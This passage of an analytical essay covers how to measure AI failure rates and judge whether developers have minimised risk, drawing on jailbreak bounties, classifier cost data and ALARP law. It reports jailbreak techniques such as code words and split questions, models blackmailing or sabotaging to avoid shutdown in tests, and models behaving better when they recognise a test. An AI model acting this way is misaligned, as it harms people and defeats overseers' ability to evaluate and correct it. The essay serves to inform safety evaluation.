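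Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, after about 50 experts tested five models on common election questions. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they did not match what chatbot users see. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots, but pointed out that chatbots and other AI services rely on those interfaces.

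The objection is fair if a test leaves out a safeguard that every user has, because the product can then look worse than it is. That may have happened when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals without the extra filters. But the developer interface is a product too, and people who use a voting guide built on it are protected only by the safeguards active there. An AI developer therefore needs a separate failure rate for each way people reach its model.

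Measuring whether a safeguard is active is also different from measuring failures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that two Claude models searched the web on 92 and 95 percent of its test questions about the midterms. Searching makes an up-to-date answer more likely, but a model can find the right page and still misread it.

### What a clean test proves

If a failure is rare, a test may not find any, even though the failure still happens in use. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we set this chance to 5 percent:

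(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5 percent of tests would have no failures. The table applies the rule to a service that handles 10 million requests a month.

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per month at that rate |
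|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to make the same claim.

The true rate may be far below the limit. After 3,000 clean trials, it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and the test cannot distinguish between them. This matters when a developer decides whether another safeguard is worth its cost. If each failure does £10 of harm on average, eliminating the failures could be worth almost nothing or as much as £100,000 a month. A developer that declines the safeguard because its test found no failures has assumed the benefit is almost nothing. Where the developer has to prove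 that it did enough, as British employers must, it should also work out whether the safeguard would be worth its cost if the benefit were £100,000 a month.

### Single tries and repeated use

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score based on single tries can miss. It contains 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

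The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then used the six attempts to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged only 85.8 percent.

Small differences between models also became large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries, but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be correct. One mistake fails the whole family, so even a low error rate per answer can fail many families. A business that uses a model for the same routine task all day has a similar problem.

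The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The researchers also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score on the 16-answer measure from 67.4 to 63.0 percent.

### Similar prompts

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but developers often write one question and then reword it. For its test of web searches, Anthropic used more than 200 questions about the midterms in three wordings each, or over 600 prompts. If a model handles "Who is running?" correctly, it will probably handle "Which candidates have filed?" too, so the second wording adds less information than a new question would.

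Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all the results in a group are the same. If the prompts come in groups of *m*, then *n* prompts provide about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found a ρ of between 0.09 and 0.20 within their families of four. Their 544 questions are therefore worth roughly 340 to 430 independent ones.

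The loss is much greater in large groups. Suppose a developer writes 30 questions and uses a program to reword each one into 100 versions. With a ρ of 0.2, these 3,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 144 independent ones. If the model passes them all, its failure rate could still be about 1 in 48, though the developer might have claimed 1 in 1,000 if it treated the prompts as independent.

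Repeating exactly the same prompt can add even less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, and 97.9 percent correctly at least once in four tries. It nearly always failed the same questions, so the extra tries revealed almost nothing new.

Prompts also have to resemble what actual users ask. A million English trials without a failure would not show how often a chatbot misleads voters who write in Spanish. Even with realistic prompts, a test may understate the failure rate, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

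### Errors by the grader

Nobody can read 3 million answers, so developers usually have another model grade them. Even a small error rate in the grader can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure.

For example, suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are failures. The grader catches 90 of these but also flags 1 percent of the good answers, which adds 9,999 false alarms. The apparent failure rate is about 1 percent, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers is a real failure.

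The developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know the grader's error rate very precisely. If the grader mistakenly flags 0.9 percent of good answers instead of the assumed 1 percent, the correction is off by about 1,000 answers, ten times the number of real failures. Having people read all the flagged answers is safer. In this example, they would read about 10,000 answers and find 90 failures.

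The other ten failures would still be missing from the count. The developer can estimate how many failures a grader misses by mixing known failures in with the other answers and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches only half, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 500 even when the grader finds no failures in 3,000 trials.

Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers in their study. They then had Claude Fable 5.2 review answers that Gemini had marked wrong, and it judged only about 3 percent of them to be possibly correct. This is good evidence that Gemini was not too harsh. But the review did not cover the answers marked right, so it could not show whether Gemini was too lenient, which is usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

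### Measurement after release

Developers can also measure failures in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of such conversations and what the model should and should not do in them. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

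| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. So we can't learn much about how concentrated these messages are among a few users by dividing one percentage by the other.

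The failure here is a bad response from ChatGPT to someone who may be in crisis, but the first two rows measure only how many such people there may be. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesired responses in recent use by about 65 percent for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. But it did not publish the rates before or after the update, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

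OpenAI published absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. However, OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to cause failures, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Outsiders could therefore see that the model had improved, but not how many people in crisis still received a bad response.

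The estimates of how many users were in crisis are also uncertain. OpenAI explained it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even an accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Clinicians who rated the model's responses in these sensitive conversations agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Agreement might be higher on easier cases. But if experts disagree on about a quarter of responses, a developer cannot use their ratings to show that it has reduced bad responses to 1 in 1,000. The developer needs a narrower definition of failure, such as not mentioning a crisis line to someone who has described a plan for suicide.

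Even very large samples may contain few relevant cases. In its analysis before the midterms, Anthropic found that about 0.002 percent of conversations included requests that broke its election rules. In a sample of 250,000, that is at most about five conversations. With a count of five, the true rate could plausibly be a third of the reported rate, or more than double it.

### Deliberate attacks

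A failure rate makes sense when people run into failures by chance, as when a voter asks about polling hours and gets a wrong answer. Attackers look for failures deliberately. Even if a model refuses 99.9 percent of the harmful requests in a test, they will try different wordings, reuse any that work and may share them with others. The percentage also depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

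The effort an attacker needs is a better measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which government experts posed as attackers and looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. They found one for every system they tested, so counting the systems they defeated would not have distinguished weak systems from strong ones.

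The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The Institute expected a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the one used on the second system.

A measure of the effort needed to attack a system needs a definition and a stated scope, just as a failure rate does. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same system could be much easier to attack with requests outside biology, where developers had often put less work into safeguards. It also found that attackers could quickly defeat the safeguards of models that anyone can download, because they can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

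Effort has weaknesses as a measure too. A figure may come from only a few experts, one of whom may have had a lucky idea early. The effort needed also falls sharply once somebody publishes a successful attack. The ten-minute test was quick partly because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. The Institute also warns that a model's willingness to answer does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

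The developer also has to decide which attackers it needs to stop. Seven hours of expert work would deter most curious teenagers, but not a well-funded group that wanted a weapon. For some failures, the developer needs to measure both how often they happen and how much effort it takes to cause them. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous information about suicide to someone who asks directly, and the developer can estimate how often this happens. Another user may keep rewording the request to get past the safeguards, so the developer also needs to know how long that takes.

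## Third step: ask which further safeguards were available and why they were declined

A low failure rate does not show that a developer has minimized failures. Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, but its developer left out a filter that would halve this rate for almost no money. Another chatbot fails ten times as often, but its developer has adopted every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under the British test, the first developer has not done enough, though the second may have.

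Safety regulators therefore ask about the alternatives. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, expects an operator to give reasoned arguments that it could not reasonably adopt any other practicable option. The UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires applicants to follow recognised standards and also consider further measures.

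### The record of options

An AI developer can answer the regulators' question with a record of the safeguards it considered. For each one, the record should give the measured effect, the cost and, if the developer declined it, the reason. In *Edwards*, the Coal Board lost because it had never compared the effect of further safeguards with their cost.

The list of further safeguards should include every candidate. If a chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses of medicines, its developer could train it further, make it look up each dose, or add a filter that checks its answers. The developer could also restrict the release by blocking questions about doses or answering them only for verified clinicians. It could postpone the release or not deploy the chatbot at all. Not deploying a new model is more realistic than closing a chemical plant that is already running, because nobody depends on the model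 yet.

Outsiders can't easily tell what a list of safeguards leaves out. As a partial remedy, HSE guidance that UKOPA quoted in 2004 described a database of risk-reduction measures to help assessors check whether operators had considered all the relevant ones. For AI, published research and competitors' products can serve the same purpose.

HSE told inspectors, in instructions it has since withdrawn, to evaluate each option or combination of options against the same baseline. This matters because safeguards often catch the same failures. If a filter alone prevents 600 of 1,000 failures and extra training alone prevents 500, the two together may prevent only 700, in which case adding the training to the filter prevents just 100 more failures.

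An AI safeguard can use computing power, cause delay, wrongly refuse requests and make the system less useful. Some of these burdens fall on users, not on the developer. According to the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance for the nuclear industry, only the duty-holder's own risk and sacrifice count under ALARP. On that view, a wrongly refused question counts as a sacrifice only if the developer loses money by it.

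Refusing to answer is sometimes dangerous, as when a parent asks about a child who has swallowed tablets. A developer could subtract this danger from the safeguard's benefit, as with the added danger to workers who change chemical drums. The record should list users' other losses separately, so that readers can include them where the law counts them, as the EU's rules on medical devices do.

"Too expensive" is not a sufficient reason for declining a safeguard. The record should give the cost, the harm the safeguard would prevent and the ratio between them.

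### An example with three safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot produces 1,000 failures a month, and its developer is considering three safeguards. Each row of the table shows the effect of adding one safeguard to those above it.

| Safeguard | Further failures prevented per month | Monthly cost | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | $50,000 | $100 |
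| B | 400 | $400,000 | $1,000 |
| C | 50 | $5 million | $100,000 |

If each failure does $5,000 of harm, A and B each cost far less than the harm they prevent. C would cost $5 million and prevent $250,000 of harm, so its cost is 20 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must adopt A and B but may decline C. If each failure does $20,000 of harm, C costs 5 times its benefit, so with a factor of 10 the developer must adopt C too.

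The developer should calculate these ratios separately for each safeguard. Suppose each failure does $5,000 of harm and the factor is 2. Assessed together, B and C cost 2.4 times the harm they prevent, so the developer could decline both, even though B alone costs only a fifth of the harm it prevents.

A narrower release can change the result. With A and B in place, 100 failures a month remain. Suppose blocking anonymous users would prevent 60 of these and cost the developer $600,000 in lost business. At $5,000 per failure, that cost is twice the harm prevented, so with a factor of 3 the developer must block them, even though it may decline C. A record that listed only A, B and C would omit this option.

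Blocking anonymous users also weakens the case for C, because fewer failures remain. If C still stopped half of them, it would prevent 20 failures instead of 50. Its cost would then be 12.5 times its benefit even at $20,000 per failure, so a developer using a factor of 10 could decline it. The order in which a developer considers safeguards can therefore affect which ones it must adopt, so the record should also show results for combinations of safeguards.

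### Who should set the two values

In the table, the developer must adopt C if the harm per failure multiplied by the disproportion factor is at least $100,000. Whoever chooses those two values therefore decides whether C is required. The developer should not choose them alone, because it pays for the safeguard while other people suffer most of the harm.

Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death. Ireland's was €2.5 million in 2015, according to a UKOPA presentation. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends using evidence-based values for deaths and other harms, partly to make official decisions more consistent. An AI developer could use such figures for failures that injure or kill people.

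The harm from a wrong polling date or an invented source is harder to value in money. The developer could start from court awards for similar harms, or from surveys of what people would pay to avoid them. Neither method is precise, so the developer should publish where its figure came from and show how the decision changes across a plausible range of values.

The disproportion factor expresses how strongly the law favours safety over cost, so legislatures, courts or regulators should set it. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors.

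Britain may soon lower the factor. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" in the law. Nail's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (2025) points out that this would affect safety law well beyond the nuclear industry. According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025), the Prime Minister accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the developer in the example could decline C even at $20,000 per failure.

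The AI laws and company frameworks described earlier set neither value. Until somebody does, the most useful figure a developer can publish is the cost per failure prevented. For C, that figure is $100,000. It does not depend on either disputed value, so readers can compare it with the values they would choose.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one set of options, defences against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of a safeguard that uses two classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

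The researchers first built a prototype that prioritized protection. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, with rewards of up to $15,000 on offer. Nobody found a single method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, a rate the researchers called impractically high.

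They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. When the main model's refusal training was the only safeguard, about 14 percent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. A record of options needs figures like these, showing how much each added safeguard reduces the risk.

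The researchers then retrained the classifiers to refuse less, and tested them on a new set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing power.

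Sharma and colleagues compared this version with three alternatives on the same tests. Each alternative used a general-purpose model with written instructions in place of specially trained classifiers. All three stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and needed more computing power. A developer can decline options like these without weighing harm against usefulness or computing power, because they are worse on all three measures.

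Attackers later found weaknesses in the first version. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared three new designs with a last-generation system of the same type as the first version:

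- The *exchange classifier* reads each answer together with the question. This makes code words easier to detect, but it uses a larger model to check answers and so costs more.
- The *two-stage cascade* screens everything with a smaller classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 10 percent of traffic, to a better one.
- The *production system* replaces the first stage with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the main model already produces while writing. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

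The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
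| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in protection. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would reveal one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

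Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 0.38 percent figure comes from the 2025 study, which used different classifiers and settings. In the 2026 comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. These rates are also averages, and Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrong refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

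The fall in computing cost changes which safeguards a developer can reasonably decline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 million a month running its model and that classifiers would prevent $200,000 of expected harm a month. The first version would add 23.7 percent to the running cost, or $2.37 million a month. Because that is nearly 12 times the benefit, the company could decline it under a disproportion factor of 10. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds roughly 1 percent, which here would be $100,000 a month. That is half the value of the harm prevented, so the company would have to adopt the system under any disproportion factor.

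The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more than the first version, so it would have been even harder to justify on its own. It became affordable because the researchers kept looking for cheaper ways to run it. When a developer declines a safeguard because of its cost, it should record what it did to reduce that cost. In instructions that have since been withdrawn, HSE similarly expected companies to adopt new technology unless they could "unequivocally" demonstrate gross disproportion.

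The two papers contain much of what a record should include, but they do not show that Anthropic minimized the risk. In 2025 the researchers capped the rate of wrong refusals on their test sets, then chose the settings that stopped the most attacks within those caps. Under the British test, they would have to ask whether somewhat higher caps would prevent enough harm to justify the extra refusals. To answer that, Anthropic would have to put a value on the harm and show the results at several settings.

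### A worked method from engineering

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at HSE, shows how to do such a calculation for a simpler model. The model uses X-ray images to classify welds as sound or as having one of three defects.

The researchers define a model's risk as the expected cost of acting on its outputs:

risk = sum of P(*s*) × P(*o* given *s*) × cost(*o*, *s*).

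Here *s* is the true state of the weld and *o* is the model's output. The sum covers every combination of the two. One term is the chance that a weld is cracked, times the chance that the model classifies a cracked weld as sound, times the cost of leaving the crack unrepaired.

The model's error rates come from a test on 246 images, and the researchers treat them as uncertain even where the model made no errors. The model correctly classified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, a defect where the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. The researchers' calculation still gives about a 1 in 64 chance that the model would classify the next such weld as sound.

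They then compare three options. An inspector can check every image at £350 per image, the model can decide alone, or a hybrid system can send an image to the inspector only when the model reports one of the two more serious defects. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and the consequences of missed defects.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
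|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound. Below that, the inspector is cheapest, because missed defects cost so much. The researchers assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it sets the hardest standard for the model to beat.

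The method also estimates how much further testing is worth. The researchers compare the expected cost of the best choice now with the expected cost if they knew the model's exact error rates before choosing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, the difference is £5,107. For sound welds, more testing is worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice. A developer could use the same reasoning to decide which uncertain failure rates to measure more precisely.

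However, the method selects the option with the lowest expected cost, which amounts to using a disproportion factor of 1. The British test can give a different answer. Suppose 90 percent of welds are sound and 10 percent are cracked. The hybrid then costs about £384 per weld and the inspector £450, so the method selects the hybrid. But about £215 of the hybrid's cost is the expected harm from cracks it misses. If all of that harm is to people, the inspector prevents £215 of harm for about £281 in extra inspection and repair costs. That is only 1.3 times the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so the operator would probably have to use the inspector.

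Developers of general-purpose chatbots would find the method harder to apply because they seldom know what a user does with an answer, whereas the weld operator knows what it will do after each output and roughly what a missed crack costs. They could still use the method for narrow failures with fairly predictable consequences, such as giving the wrong dose or the wrong voting deadline.

### What rivals' practice proves

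A safeguard that a competitor uses is an obvious one to include in the record, but in Britain a higher standard adopted by a few companies binds the others only once HSE has recognised it as good practice. HSE notes that those companies may have adopted it because they want to be the best at everything they do, or because they agreed extra protection with their staff.

This rule has advantages. Smaller companies should not have to copy a safeguard that does little just because a rich competitor bought it. Companies might also pressure each other not to make voluntary improvements if each one immediately became compulsory for the whole industry.

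But the rule depends on a regulator that evaluates new safeguards and decides which ones everyone must use. HSE does this for British workplaces. AI has few settled standards of this kind, so a developer that applied the rule literally could ignore its competitors' safeguards indefinitely.

Where no good practice exists, HSE's presumption in favour of adopting a safeguard supports a stricter approach. HSE also suggests that designers of new plants compare the safety of their designs with that of other "best practice" designs. The American court in *The T.J. Hooper* went further, holding tug owners liable for lacking radios that few of their competitors supplied.

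If one AI developer uses a safeguard successfully at a known cost, a competitor can no longer claim that the safeguard is impossible, and needs evidence to claim that its own cost would be far higher. A reasonable rule would be that the competitor should adopt the safeguard, use something at least as effective, or record why neither is reasonably practicable in its own case.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses a two-stage system. A first filter that needs little compute looks for dangerous topics and passes suspicious text to a classifier that needs more. A third company that sells an equally capable model without such a system should have to explain why, given Anthropic's figures and the fact that two leading companies already use one.

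A developer may have good reasons for declining a safeguard. A company that builds products on someone else's model may be unable to use Anthropic's probe because it cannot see the model's internal calculations. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot rely on a filter that users can switch off, though it would then have to consider a narrower release. A small model may be too weak in chemistry to help anyone make a weapon. The UK's *Ways of Working* similarly accepts practice from elsewhere as evidence only if it is "genuinely relevant" to the circumstances.

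If no developer uses a safeguard, that proves much less. Every developer may have rejected it for good reasons, or none may have tried it. An outsider can tell which only if at least one developer has published its measurements.

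## Fourth step: tell a safer model from a better test score

A developer can cut the failure rate it measures without making its model safer outside the test. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for 10 percent of medicines, and its developer tests it on 200 medicines. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the correct doses for those 200, the measured rate falls almost to zero, but the chatbot still gives the wrong dose for 10 percent of all other medicines.

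This also distorts the record of options. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a month and appears to prevent 1,000 failures a month appears to cost $100 per failure prevented. If it really prevents only 50, the cost is $2,000 per failure prevented, and the developer may have rejected a better safeguard because this one looked cheap.

### Training on the test

Anthropic ran into this problem with what it calls *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working with tools takes a harmful action to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. In one test's fictional scenario, a model learns from emails that the employee who plans to wipe it is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of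 22 percent of trials on the three tests.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When they used new examples in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

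The problem was nearly solved on these three tests, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better behaved in general.

Another set of training examples did carry over. In these, the model only advised a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to get something reasonable. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of dilemmas, yet it improved the three test scores by as much. The model trained on it also had the best overall result of those compared on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude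 rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. In another experiment, this combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

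Kutasov and colleagues think training on the test is sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. If a developer claims only to have blocked that jailbreak, a test made up of similar attempts is the right one. A good score on that test would not support a claim that the model resists jailbreaks in general.

The success with advice may also be unusual. Lindsey (2026), speaking for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller and older models, and they acknowledge that the methods may work less well as models improve.

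A judge can check whether an improvement is real by changing details that should not matter. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Changing the setting, such as from chat to tool use, can reveal even more. Nearly all the relevant safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the training failed to prevent misbehaviour when the models used tools. A developer that tested the models only in chat would have missed this misbehaviour.

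These checks matter more as it becomes easier to improve a score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For all ten, it found a fix that raised the target scores without making the models less capable. Each fix supports a claim of minimization only if it also works on tests that Claude was not trying to improve.

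### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it has worked out that it is in a test. Let *r* be the share of test prompts that it recognises, *a* its failure rate on those prompts and *b* its failure rate on the rest. Then

measured failure rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Suppose two models never fail when they recognise a test, and fail 10 percent of the time otherwise. The older model recognises 20 percent of the test prompts as tests, so its measured failure rate is 8 percent. The newer one recognises 80 percent, so its measured rate is 2 percent. The developer could announce a 75 percent reduction in failures, although both models fail equally often with real users.

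A test with no failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure normally suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90 percent of them as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 300 trials are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised every trial as a test, the results don't show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

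Testers can estimate *r* by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but this misses any recognition that doesn't appear there. They can also give the model a mix of test and real transcripts to sort. Sorting them correctly shows only that the problem is possible, because the model may not use that ability during a test.

A more direct method is to find the model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, suppress it and run the test again. If the model misbehaves more, recognising the test was probably improving its score. Suppressing any activity can disturb a model, so the researchers should also suppress unrelated activity for comparison.

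Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known example. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, recounts that the model scored "0% misaligned" on Anthropic's tests because it had realised that they were tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model reports that in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated auditor, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity related to this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

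Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's near-zero blackmail rate to its training on artificial dilemmas. Both explanations could be right, because a model trained on thousands of artificial dilemmas may have learned to spot them.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its auditing tool Petri more realistic scenarios. Realism helps only until models learn to notice smaller clues, so a developer needs to measure how well each new model recognises tests.

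That measurement is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected. In particular, a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Lindsey gives two examples from the companies' own reports. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

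When a 2026 model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the developer therefore has weaker evidence than it would have had a year earlier. Tools that read a model's internal activity directly may eventually make up for this. Anthropic already uses some of them, but Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Which evidence to trust

The developer's own test is usually the weakest evidence for a claim of minimization. Tests kept from its training team are better, an outside evaluator's tests are better still, and data from real use is stronger than any of these. The best evidence comes from an outsider who can inspect the company's internal records. This order assumes that everyone is equally careful, since a good internal test is better evidence than a sloppy outside one.

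A developer's own test can show that a failure exists, and it makes it easy to compare two versions of a model under the same conditions. But the developer chooses the questions and the grader, and may have adjusted the model until it passed. The test may also become too easy. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had become saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between them.

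Holding a test back from the training team prevents the team from training on it, but the score can still mislead if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 2 percent, and tries each on 1,000 held-back prompts. The average version fails 20 times, but the luckiest will typically fail only about 12 times. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will claim a failure rate of 1.2 percent, when a new set of prompts would show about 2 percent. Holding a test back also doesn't protect against a model that recognises tests.

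An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a good score and can choose questions the developer did not expect. But evaluators may get only a few days of access or an early version of the model, and they may not know which safeguards are active. They also cannot tell from a model's answers whether the developer has withheld worse results.

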